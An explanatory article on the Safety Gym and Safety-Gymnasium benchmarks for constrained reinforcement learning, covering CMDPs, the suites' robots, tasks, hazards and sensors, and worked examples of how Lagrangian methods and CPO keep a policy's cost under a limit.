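# Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium: navigation benchmarks for constrained reinforcement learning

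## Reinforcement learning with a reward and a separate cost

Safety Gym is a suite of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019 for research on safe reinforcement learning. In each task, a robot moves through a cluttered arena to earn a reward, while a second signal, the cost, counts the steps on which it does something unsafe. The learning algorithm has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the average cost under a limit. Researchers at Peking University rebuilt the suite in 2023 as Safety-Gymnasium, replaced its rudimentary camera input with more realistic scenes, and added tasks for several agents and tasks with a speed limit. The tasks in both suites are constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs).

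### A robot in a room

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. For example, the agent might control a robot that has to cross a room to reach a marker while avoiding forbidden patches of floor. Everything the agent interacts with, including the floor, the marker and the robot's own body, is called the environment.

At each time step, the agent receives an observation (such as the distance to nearby patches and the direction of the marker), chooses an action (how hard to drive and how sharply to turn), and receives a number called the reward. A designer might give a small reward for each bit of progress toward the marker and a larger one for reaching it, then move the marker so that the robot sets off again.

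A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. *Part 1*, the first chapter of OpenAI's reinforcement learning tutorial, distinguishes deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same situation, from stochastic ones, which draw the action from a probability distribution. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. An episode is one run of the task from start to cut-off, conventionally 1,000 steps in these suites, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Returns vary between episodes because the starting layout varies and the policy itself may be random, so the usual aim is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over a very large number of episodes.

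That aim does not take the patches into account, so if the quickest way to the marker crosses one, the policy with the highest expected return drives across it. The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each step on a patch, but would have to guess the right size of penalty before training starts. Safety Gym instead leaves the reward unchanged and has the environment issue a separate cost, which is 1 on every step the robot spends on a patch and 0 on every other step. The sum over an episode is the episodic cost. A robot that spends 60 of its 1,000 steps on patches has an episodic cost of 60, however much reward it collected.

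### Mistakes made while learning

An untrained agent has no information about the patches and learns that they carry a cost by driving onto them, usually many times. This is harmless when the patches are squares painted on a floor, but an industrial arm learning to assemble a new product could damage itself or the plant, or injure someone nearby, while experimenting (Achiam, Held and colleagues, *Constrained Policy Optimization*, 2017). OpenAI's post announcing the suite, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives a similar example of an arm flailing at random at the start of training. OpenAI acknowledges that a factory arm can be fenced off, but worries about systems that work in a wider range of conditions, where no simple barrier will do. Researchers call the general difficulty the safe exploration problem.

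How much cost during training matters depends on where the training happens. A team that trains in simulation and then loads the policy onto a physical robot can tolerate a lot of cost during training, but it still needs the finished policy to be safe. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei acknowledged that developers at the time trained their agents mostly or entirely in simulation, where a collision hurts nobody. They argued for working on the problem anyway because they expected simulators to fall short on complicated matters such as the interaction of people with AI systems, and training to move into the real world as a result.

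A finished policy's average cost per episode is different from the cost the agent incurred while learning that policy. Ray and colleagues measure the latter by the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. Suppose that training lasts 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and that the limit is an average episodic cost of 25. One agent averages 80 over the first half of training and 20 over the second half. Its finished policy is within the limit, but its cost rate is 0.05, or 50 per episode, which is twice the limit. Another agent holds steady at 24 throughout and has a cost rate of 0.024. The first agent looks slightly safer if we compare only the finished policies, but it incurred about twice as much cost during training.

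Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose cost swings sharply up and down can have the same cost rate as a steady run, even though such swings would be undesirable on a real machine.

### The constrained Markov decision process

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit.

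Take the case of a single cost and an episode of 1,000 steps. Write π for a policy, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, c₁, c₂ and so on for the costs, d for the cost limit, and E for the average over episodes played with π. Then:

R(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀₀] is the expected return,

C(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀] is the expected episodic cost,

and the problem is to **maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d**.

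A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the optimal policy is the feasible one with the highest expected return. If there are several costs, a policy has to meet every limit. Ray and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by combining all kinds of unsafe event into one cost.

The limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so individual episodes can exceed it. A policy that stays off the patches in nine episodes out of ten and spends 240 steps on them in the tenth has an expected episodic cost of 24, which is feasible at a limit of 25. Applications that cannot tolerate the tenth episode need a different kind of constraint. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang et al., 2022) describes probabilistic constraints, under which the total must stay within the limit with at least a stated probability, and instantaneous constraints, which apply at each step. The limit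 on the expected total is still the usual choice. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026), a recent successor to the two suites, describes it as the most widely adopted approach in the field and uses it for that reason.

Papers also differ in how they add up the cost. Achiam and colleagues use a discounted sum, in which a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Safety-Gymnasium*. Ray and colleagues use the plain sum over the episode throughout. Tomilin and colleagues define their problem with the discounted sum, but report the plain one and call a policy safe when it stays below 25. With γ at 0.99, a robot that is unsafe on every fourth step has a discounted cost of about 25 and a plain episodic cost of 250.

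The definition of a CMDP also doesn't cover training. It defines which policies are acceptable and which of those is best. As Ray and colleagues point out, it does not by itself provide a way to explore safely or to measure whether an agent has done so. An agent could exceed the cost limit in every training episode and still count as having solved the problem if it ended with the optimal policy.

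The standard reference on constrained Markov decision processes is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which Routledge dates to 30 March 1999 in its *Stochastic Modeling Series*. Routledge describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, low losses and high throughput, that minimises one cost while keeping the others within bounds. One chapter covers the control of a queue with one server. When the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the optimal policy. But a robot's position and speed vary continuously, and a learning agent does not know the transition probabilities at the start. Achiam and colleagues developed their algorithm because they saw a lack of methods for high-dimensional control problems of this sort.

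### Three policies and two limits

Suppose the robot in the room can choose from only three policies. The first drives straight at the marker, the second goes around most of the patches, and the third barely moves.

| Policy | Expected return | Expected episodic cost | Feasible at d = 25 | Feasible at d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 30 | 60 | no | no |
| Detour | 18 | 24 | yes | no |
| Timid | 2 | 0 | yes | yes |

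At d = 25 the straight policy exceeds the cost limit, so it is ruled out despite its return of 30. Of the other two, the detour is optimal because it has the higher return. The timid policy's cost is 24 units lower, but policies within the limit are compared only on return. At d = 0 only the timid policy is feasible, so it is optimal with a return of 2. The detour remains optimal down to a limit of 24, but at 23.9 the best feasible return drops from 18 to 2.

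That is the answer if the agent must use the same policy in every episode. If it can choose a policy at random before each episode, it can do a little better at d = 25. Choosing the straight policy with probability 1/36 and the detour otherwise gives an expected cost of exactly 25 and an expected return of about 18.3. Randomizing does not help at d = 0, because costs are never negative. An expected cost of zero therefore requires zero cost in essentially every episode, so any chance of choosing the straight policy or the detour breaks the limit.

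Randomising gains very little here, but it can gain much more in other problems. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, gives an example with two positions, left and right. An agent on the left may stay or move right. Moving earns 1 point on the objective and loses 1 point on a second score, whose average must be at least zero. An agent that starts on the right stays there and gains 1 point on both. Suppose only the first step counts and the agent starts on the left three times out of four. Always moving breaks the constraint, and never moving gives an average objective of 0.25. Moving one time in three meets the constraint exactly and gives 0.5, double the best that any feasible deterministic policy achieves.

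An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, whereas a constrained one may need a policy that chooses some actions at random. For discounted problems, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single cost limit, the policy therefore has to randomize between two actions in at most one state. The blog post also objects on practical grounds that a self-driving car that acts at random is hard to explain and hard to hold anyone accountable for.

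### From TRPO to CRAX

Much of the work on these suites builds on two general-purpose learning algorithms that ignore cost unless modified. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which at each update searches for the policy with the best estimated return inside a trust region, a bound on how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which replaces the explicit bound with a clipped objective that removes the incentive to make any action much more or much less probable in a single update.

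In 2017 Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which builds a cost limit into a trust-region update. They presented it as the first general-purpose policy search algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning to guarantee that the policy nearly satisfies the constraints at every iteration of training. Achiam also created Safety Gym with two co-authors, and OpenAI released it on 21 November 2019. OpenAI said at the time that researchers had not agreed on how to formalise safe exploration, and it proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the most sensible formalism.

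Ji and colleagues released Safety-Gymnasium in 2023. They rebuilt Safety Gym for scientific reasons and also because it relied on mujoco-py to connect to its physics simulator, and mujoco-py's developers had stopped supporting it after 2021. In June 2026, Tomilin and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology released CRAX, which runs the simulation on graphics processors to speed up training. Its navigation and velocity tasks are based on those in Safety-Gymnasium.

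## Safety Gym in 2019: robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has two parts. One is an environment builder, which assembles simulated scenes from a menu of robots, tasks and obstacles. The other is a fixed set of 27 tasks that Ray and colleagues made with the builder so that researchers could compare algorithms on the same problems. Both run on the physics simulator MuJoCo. The scenes are inspired by practical safety problems in robot control but do not simulate any of them exactly.

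### Point, Car and Doggo

The simplest robot, Point, moves in a plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forward or backward. A small square on its front shows which way it is facing and helps it push a box. Car has two parallel wheels with separate motors and a free-rolling rear wheel, like simple classroom robots. The agent controls each motor separately, so it has to drive both wheels alike to go straight and differently to turn.

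Doggo is a four-legged robot with two controls at each hip and one at each knee, so the agent chooses twelve numbers at every step. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, which might well make a walking robot fall over and stay down. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that random actions should keep it upright and move it some distance, which gives the agent some useful experience to start from.

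Every control takes a value between −1 and 1. Ray and colleagues chose how these values map to the robot's movements partly by hand-tuning and partly by keeping MuJoCo's defaults, and they caution that better choices may exist. The mapping could matter most for methods that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one before the robot carries it out, because it affects which safe action counts as nearest.

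### Goal, Button and Push

In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a green circle. When it does, the circle moves to a new random place while everything else stays where it is. In Button, the arena contains several fixed buttons and the robot has to touch the highlighted one, after which the environment picks the next one. In Push, the robot has to push a yellow box into a green circle, which then moves as it does in Goal.

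Each task can give a sparse reward, which comes only on success, or a dense one, which adds a reward for progress. With a sparse reward, an untrained robot gets no reward until it succeeds by chance. All 27 benchmark tasks use the dense version. In Goal and Button, the dense part rewards the robot for getting closer to the target. In Push, it rewards the robot separately for getting closer to the box and for moving the box closer to the circle. The reward for approaching the box stops once the robot is within a set distance, which defaults to 0.4 metres in *engine.py*, the file in OpenAI's code that builds the scenes.

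The builder also has three debugging tasks, which reward the robot for running along a straight line, moving upward, or running in a circle. Ray and colleagues left them out of the benchmark.

### Five things to avoid

The builder offers five kinds of unsafe element. They all give the robot something to stay away from, but their physics differ.

| Element | What it is | What happens when the robot meets it | Default cost |
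|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor | Nothing; the robot drives through | 1 on each step inside the circle |
| Vase | A small, light block | The block slides away | 1 on each step that the robot touches it or it is moving |
| Pillar | A tall, fixed cylinder | The robot stops | 1 on each step of contact |
| Wrong button | A small, fixed sphere | The robot stops | 1 when the robot presses it |
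| Gremlin | A box that travels around a small circle | The two collide | 1 when the robot touches it |

An agent that ignores cost still has a reason to steer around pillars, which block its way, but not around hazards, which don't. Vases give it only a weak reason, because they barely slow the robot down. Hitting a vase can continue to add cost after contact ends if the vase keeps sliding.

Pressing a button earns the robot a reward if the button is highlighted and incurs a cost if it is not. Gremlins are the only elements that move by themselves. By default, each one travels around a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres, so a robot standing still on that path can incur a cost.

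Users of the builder choose how many of each element to include. Placing an object in a scene does not give it a cost or give the robot a sensor for it; each has its own setting. In an example from OpenAI's README, the guide that comes with the code, a Car pushes a box among four hazards and four vases, and only the hazards carry a cost. If a user turns on the cost but forgets the sensor, the robot incurs costs from things it cannot detect.

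### What the robot senses

The robot has sensors for its own motion: an accelerometer, a gyroscope for rotation, a magnetometer for orientation and a velocimeter for speed. Robots with joints also report the angles and speeds of those joints. The code converts each hinge angle into its sine and cosine because Ray and colleagues wanted small movements to produce small changes in the observation. With raw angles, a joint that turned just 2 degrees could change its reading from 359 to 1.

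The robot detects objects mainly with a simulated version of lidar, the laser sensor that many real robots use to measure distances. Safety Gym has two versions of this sensor. The default, pseudo-lidar, uses the known position of every object instead of tracing rays. The program calculates each object's distance and direction from the robot and records the result in one of several bins, which divide the circle around the robot into equal angles. Each kind of object, such as hazards or vases, has its own set of bins.

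OmniSafe (2023), a code library for safe reinforcement learning, contains a version of this routine for the successor suite, with 16 bins and a range of 3 metres. OpenAI's README uses the same two numbers in its example. An object at distance x gives a reading of

**max(0, 3 − x) / 3**,

which is 0 for anything 3 metres away or farther and rises to 1 when the object's centre coincides with the robot's.

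Suppose the centre of a hazard is 0.9 metres away, 30 degrees from straight ahead. Each bin covers 22.5 degrees, so the hazard falls in the second bin, which spans 22.5 to 45 degrees, and the reading there is 0.7. The routine also adds weaker signals to the neighbouring bins. The hazard is a third of the way across its own bin, so the third bin gets a third of the reading, about 0.23, and the first bin gets two thirds, about 0.47. Without these extra signals, a hazard that crossed from one bin to the next would make one reading drop to zero and another jump from zero. The extra signals also help the agent judge where in the bin the hazard is. A second hazard 2.1 metres away in the same direction would give a reading of 0.3, but the bin keeps only the larger number, so the nearer hazard hides the farther one.

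The other version, which the code calls natural lidar, traces one ray outward for each bin and measures the distance at which it first hits an object of the right kind. This is closer to how a real sensor works, but it can miss objects that stand between rays. With 16 rays, neighbouring rays are about 0.39 metres apart at a distance of 1 metre, so a vase of the default width, 0.2 metres, can produce no reading. Pseudo-lidar would give a reading of about 0.67 for the same vase. Ray and colleagues preferred pseudo-lidar because it behaves better for some types of object. Tasks are significantly more difficult with natural lidar, according to the *Objects* page in the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor.

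In both versions, each set of bins detects only one kind of object, so a pillar between the robot and the goal does not hide the goal as it would from a real sensor. The robot gets no map of the arena, and a single lidar reading does not show which way a gremlin is moving. Videos display the readings as rings of small lights floating above the robot, which have no effect on the physics. The suite can also supply a camera image, but OpenAI had not tested that option extensively and gave it low priority.

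### New layouts and three levels

Safety Gym generates a new layout at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues worried that agents could succeed on many earlier benchmarks, including the Atari games, with little or no ability to generalise. If the layout never changed, a robot could memorise one safe route and repeat it.

To make a layout, the program places the objects one at a time at random positions and rejects any position too close to an object already there. If it fails 100 times with the same object, it scraps the layout and starts over. It also checks that the robot's starting position does not incur a cost.

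Ray and colleagues did not set aside layouts for testing, although they note that the builder makes this easy. A good score therefore shows that a policy can handle new arrangements of familiar objects, but not that it can handle a different kind of scene.

The benchmark includes every combination of the three robots and the three tasks at three levels of difficulty, which makes 27. The nine level 0 tasks have no unsafe elements and carry no cost. They let a researcher check whether an algorithm can do the task at all before asking whether it can do it safely. The other 18 are for research on constrained reinforcement learning:

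| Task | What carries a cost at level 1 | What carries a cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards | More hazards, and vases |
| Button | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push | Hazards | More hazards, and pillars |

Level 1 also has one vase in Goal and one pillar in Push, but hitting them does not add to the cost signal. Ray and colleagues also suggest training an agent on level 1 and then moving it to level 2 to see how quickly it adapts to stricter safety requirements on the same task.

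Safety-Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor, keeps these tasks and publishes the number of objects in each. Its version of Push has two hazards and one pillar that carries no cost at level 1, and four hazards and four pillars at level 2. In Goal, the number of objects that carry a cost rises from 8 at level 1 to 20 at level 2. The square in which the program places them also grows, from 3 metres on a side to 4, so the number per square metre rises by only about 40 percent.

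By default, each step of an episode covers ten steps of the physics simulation. When an episode reaches its 1,000-step limit, the original code reports this as if the task had finished. *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), which adapts Safety Gym for Horizon Robotics' own learning library, describes this as incorrect and stops one step early to avoid it. Treating a time limit as a true ending can affect learning, because the agent may learn to expect no further reward from the robot's last position.

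At every step the environment returns a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, as well as the combined cost that Ray and colleagues used in their experiments. In the benchmark the combined cost never exceeds 1 per step, so a robot that hits a vase while inside a hazard incurs the same combined cost as one that is only inside the hazard.

### An episode of PointGoal1

PointGoal1 is the Goal task at level 1 with the Point robot. The object counts here come from the *Goal* page in the documentation of Safety-Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor, and the sizes come from OmniSafe's code for the same task. By default, OpenAI's original code gives a reward of 1 per metre of progress and 1 per goal.

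The program scatters eight hazards and one vase over a square with 3-metre sides. Each hazard has a radius of 0.2 metres, and the goal has a radius of 0.3 metres. If the hazards don't overlap, they cover about a ninth of the square. The agent receives 48 lidar readings, 16 each for the goal, the hazards and the vase, plus readings from the robot's body sensors.

Suppose the robot starts 1.6 metres from the centre of the goal and moves 2 centimetres per step, a speed made up for this example. It drives straight for the goal and reaches the edge after 1.3 metres, or 65 steps. Each step brings it 0.02 metres closer and earns a reward of 0.02, for a total of 1.3. Reaching the goal earns another 1, which brings the return so far to 2.3.

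If a hazard is centred halfway between the robot's starting point and the centre of the goal, the robot takes 20 steps to cross it and incurs a cost of 20. The reward on those steps is still 0.02, the same as on clear floor. Only the position of the robot's centre counts, so part of its body can hang over the edge of a hazard without incurring a cost. If the robot bumps into the vase, the vase slides away and the collision incurs no cost, but an untrained agent can't tell in advance that vases are harmless here and hazards are not.

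The robot could instead follow the edge of the hazard, just outside it. The only drawback is that the trip is about 5 centimetres, or three steps, longer. The robot still earns 1.3 for progress, because the rewards for getting closer and the penalties for moving away add up to the overall change in distance, whatever the route.

When the robot reaches the goal, the program moves the goal to a new spot, clear of the other objects, and remeasures the robot's distance from it, so the robot is not penalised for the move. The hazards stay in place. If every trip were like the first, the direct robot would reach 15 goals in 1,000 steps and incur a cost of 300, while the careful one would reach 14 and incur none.

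The arithmetic suggests that a skilled driver could stay safe in this task without giving up much reward, although real trips vary in length, some have several hazards close together, and the robot needs time to turn and slow down. An agent that starts with no skill has to learn to drive and to avoid hazards at the same time.

### Costs without consequences

In OpenAI's videos of the suite, a red light flashes around the robot whenever it does something unsafe. A robot in a hazard incurs a cost, but the hazard does not slow it, damage it or knock it off course, and the episode continues to its 1,000-step limit. This helps training because one episode can give the agent dozens of examples of what not to do. However, many real dangers are different, because a single mistake can wreck the machine and end the job.

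Because the cost counts steps, it also depends on how long the robot spends in a hazard. A robot that crossed the hazard above at 4 centimetres per step would incur a cost of 10, half that of the slower robot. But driving through faster would hardly be safer if the circle stood for a patch of floor where people were working. A step just inside the edge of a hazard also adds the same cost as a step at its centre. Some code offers a graded cost instead. OmniSafe, for example, has an option in which the cost rises steadily from 0 at the edge to 2 at the centre.

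The arena has no walls by default. The program places objects inside a square, but the robot can drive out of it and stay outside for the rest of the episode. This would earn very little reward but satisfy any cost limit the robot had not already exceeded on the way out.

Safety Gym provides the costs but sets no such limit, leaving the system's designer to decide how much cost is acceptable. With a limit of 25, the robot in the example could make one slow trip through the middle of a hazard and take five more unsafe steps without exceeding it. Ray and colleagues chose that limit for their own experiments and used it for all 18 constrained tasks, from Point with a few hazards to Doggo in the most crowded arenas.

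## How PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO enforce a cost limit

PPO and TRPO ignore cost by themselves, and researchers have mostly added a cost limit to them in two ways. Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and adjust the size of the penalty during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) solves a small optimisation problem at every update to find the policy change that most increases return while keeping the predicted cost under the limit.

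### From a limit to a penalty

Lagrangian methods combine the expected return R(π), the expected episodic cost C(π) and the cost limit d into one expression with a penalty weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative:

**L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)**

Ray and colleagues state the problem as a max-min, in which we look for the policy that maximises the lowest value L can take as λ varies. This is equivalent to the constrained problem. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and a large enough λ makes L arbitrarily low. If a policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. Maximising over policies therefore excludes every infeasible policy and picks the one with the highest return from the rest.

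In practice the algorithms hold λ still, improve the policy at that penalty, and then adjust λ. Take the straight, detour and timid policies again, with returns of 30, 18 and 2 and costs of 60, 24 and 0. At a fixed λ the term λd is the same for all three, so they can be ranked by return minus λ times cost:

| λ | Straight | Detour | Timid | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 13.2 | 2 | Straight |
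| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 2 | Detour |
| 0.8 | −18 | −1.2 | 2 | Timid |

The straight policy scores highest when λ is below 1/3, the detour between 1/3 and 2/3, and the timid policy above that. A designer who knew this could fix λ at 0.5 to get the detour, but the right value is hard to guess. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties, a weight of 1 gave a policy with enormous costs, and a weight of 5 gave one that never learned to earn any reward. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The best value depended on both the task and the cost limit.

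Lagrangian algorithms avoid the guess by learning λ. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d), and moving λ downhill gives the update

**λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))**,

where η is a learning rate. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The max keeps it from going negative, which would amount to paying the robot to drive through hazards.

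If the agent in the room example could switch at once to the best policy for the current λ, and η were very small, training would alternate between the two policies. With λ starting at 0.5, the agent takes the detour. Its cost of 24 is 1 below the limit, so λ falls by η at each update until it drops below 1/3. The straight policy then becomes best. Its cost of 60 is 35 above the limit, so λ rises by 35η, which makes the detour best again. The agent therefore takes the detour about 35 times for every time it drives straight. Averaged over training, this gives a cost of 25 and a return of about 18.3, the same as the best random mixture of the two policies. At any one update, however, the agent follows only one of them, and in about one update in 36 that policy has a cost of 60.

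### The training loop

Each batch of experience changes a neural network only a little, so the network can't jump between policies like this. The multiplier changes alongside it. One pass through the training loop goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps and records the reward and cost at each one. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps, or 30 full episodes, for Point and Car and twice as many for Doggo.
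2. The program averages the episodic cost over the batch and updates λ.
3. For every action in the batch, the program estimates two advantages. The reward advantage, Aᵣ, is how much more future reward the action brings than the policy's average action in the same situation. The cost advantage, A_c, is the same comparison for cost.
4. The program combines them into a single number, **A = (Aᵣ − λA_c) / (1 + λ)**.
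5. PPO or TRPO changes the policy so that actions with a positive A become more probable and actions with a negative A less so.
6. The program refits its value estimates to the new data, and the loop starts again.

Suppose an action brings 0.5 more reward and one more unsafe step than average. Its combined advantage is 0.25 at λ = 0.2, so the update makes the action more likely, but −0.25 at λ = 1, so the update makes it less likely.

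The "average" in step 3 comes from two neural networks, one that predicts future reward from the current observation and one that predicts future cost. Some earlier work used a single network trained on reward and penalty together. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) kept the two separate because λ can change quickly, and each change would make a single network's predictions out of date. They also divided by 1 + λ, since a large multiplier could otherwise cause a policy change big enough to destabilise learning. The division turns the two advantages into a weighted average, so each counts for half at λ = 1, and cost counts for nine tenths at λ = 9.

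Steps 1 to 4 can be the same in PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* presents both as the ordinary algorithm with the penalty and the multiplier update added. They differ in step 5. PPO makes many small gradient steps on the same batch. For each action it computes ρ, the new probability divided by the old one, and maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ clipped to a range around 1. The range is 0.8 to 1.2 in the *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for SafePO, the algorithm library published with Safety-Gymnasium. Once an unsafe action is 20 percent less probable than before, reducing its probability further in that update does not increase the objective, however large λ is.

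TRPO takes one large step per batch. It computes a direction from the combined advantage and moves as far in that direction as the trust region allows, so the multiplier changes the step's direction but hardly affects its length.

### Two updates by hand

SafePO starts λ at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25. Suppose the first batch has an average episodic cost of 60. With plain gradient steps,

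λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (60 − 25) = 1.226.

Before this update, cost made up about 0.1 percent of the weight in the combined advantage. Now it makes up 55 percent. If the agent responds by cutting its cost to 10 in the next batch, then

λ = 1.226 + 0.035 × (10 − 25) = 0.701.

The agent's cost is now 15 below the limit, yet cost still has 41 percent of the weight. If the cost stays at 10, the multiplier drops to 0.176 and then to zero, where the max keeps it from going negative. The agent then has no penalty for driving through hazards, and it will probably start to do so again.

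This happens because λ adds up past violations. It keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even while the cost is falling, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit and pushes the cost well below it. λ then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit, where it is too low to stop the cost from overshooting again. The oscillation in λ therefore lags the oscillation in cost by a quarter of a cycle, and Stooke and colleagues show this lag throughout a run on DoggoButton1.

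They explain the pattern with an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. Write x for the policy's weights and g(x) for the excess cost, and let training proceed in tiny steps. Then the weights obey

**x″ + A x′ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0**,

the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls the cost back to the limit with a stiffness set by α, the multiplier's learning rate. The matrix A is the friction, and it depends on how sharply the objective and the constraint curve. With too little friction, the cost swings back and forth across the limit before it settles.

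### What Adam does to the multiplier

Most papers print the plain formula, and it appears in the comments of OmniSafe's code. The code itself instead defines a loss of −λ times the excess cost, passes this to an optimizer, and resets λ to zero if the update makes it negative. SafePO does the same using Adam, a common optimizer that divides each step by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also uses an Adam step in its multiplier update.

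Adam gives very different numbers. Its first step is about as large as the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size, so a first batch with a cost of either 60 or 600 takes λ from 0.001 to 0.036. Adam also averages the current gradient with earlier ones. With its usual settings, if the cost drops to 10 in the second batch after a cost of 60 in the first, λ still rises to about 0.047, because the excess of 35 from the first batch outweighs the shortfall of 15.

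Plain gradient steps would have taken λ to 1.226 and back down to 0.701 by then. Adam needs about 35 updates in the same direction to reach 1.226, or 700,000 environment steps at the 20,000 per update that Spoor and colleagues used. SafePO uses Adam for smoothness, according to its documentation. With Adam, one noisy batch can't raise the penalty sharply, but the penalty also rises no faster for an agent that starts with a very high cost than for one slightly over the limit.

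Either way, someone has to choose the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. According to OmniSafe's documentation, large values can lead to low reward and small ones to violations. Ji and colleagues report that a high learning rate causes excessive oscillation. Stooke and colleagues found that as they raised the rate, the swings in cost shrank and eventually vanished, but the multiplier fluctuated wildly and the return fell. Both groups may be describing the same problem, one looking at the multiplier and the other at the cost.

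### How CPO chooses an update

CPO computes a new multiplier from the current batch each time it chooses a policy change. It doesn't carry one over between updates because a multiplier adjusted in response to past violations can't keep the policy near the limit throughout training.

CPO has to predict a new policy's cost before running it. The difference in cost between the new policy and the old one exactly equals the old policy's cost advantage, averaged over the states and actions of the new policy, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent has no data on the states the new policy will visit, so CPO uses the states in the old policy's batch instead. This is a good approximation if the two policies behave alike, which the trust region ensures. CPO predicts the change in return the same way.

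Even this approximate problem is too hard to solve directly for a network with thousands of weights. CPO simplifies it once more, treating return and cost as straight-line functions of the change in weights, x, and the distance between the policies as a quadratic one:

**maximise g·x, subject to b·x ≤ slack and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ**

Here g is the gradient of the return, b is the gradient of the cost, and the slack is the cost limit minus the current cost. The matrix H measures how strongly each combination of weight changes alters the action probabilities, and δ is the size of the trust region. With one cost limit, the solution has a closed form:

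**x = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − νb)**

The number ν weights cost relative to return, as λ does, and μ scales the step to fit the trust region. CPO calculates both by formula from g, b, H, the slack and δ. If every change inside the trust region keeps the predicted cost under the limit, ν is zero and CPO takes an ordinary TRPO step. H is too large to invert for a real network, so CPO uses TRPO's approximate method instead.

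CPO then checks the proposed step on the batch without the straight-line simplification. If the predicted cost is over the limit or the policy has moved too far, CPO shortens the step and checks again. This is called a backtracking line search.

Sometimes a bad update leaves the policy so far over the limit that no change within the trust region can bring it back under. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that lowers the predicted cost the most, x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b, again with a line search.

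### A CPO step in two dimensions

In an example with a two-weight policy, H is the identity matrix and the trust region is a circle of radius 1 (so δ is ½). The reward gradient is (1, 0) and the cost gradient is (0.8, 0.6), so the step that increases reward most also raises the cost. The slack is 0.2.

TRPO would step to (1, 0), gaining 1 in return and adding 0.8 to the cost, four times the slack. The best permitted step lies where the edge of the circle meets the line 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ = 0.2. To find it, go 0.2 in the direction of the cost gradient and then √(1 − 0.2²), or about 0.98, at right angles to it, in the direction (0.6, −0.8):

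x = 0.2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.98 × (0.6, −0.8) ≈ (0.75, −0.66).

The return rises by 0.75 and the cost by exactly 0.2. The closed form gives the same point, with ν ≈ 0.678 and μ ≈ 0.612.

TRPO-Lagrangian would step in the direction g − λb from the same position, but with the λ carried over from earlier batches. The table uses the two values of λ from the hand calculation.

| Weight on cost | Step | Change in return | Change in cost |
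|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | +1.00 | +0.80 |
| ν = 0.678 (CPO) | (0.75, −0.66) | +0.75 | +0.20 |
| λ = 1.226 | (0.03, −1.00) | +0.03 | −0.58 |

If λ, the weight on cost, is too low, the policy exceeds the cost limit, and if it is too high, the update sacrifices nearly all of the available return. CPO sets λ based on the gap between the policy's current cost and the limit.

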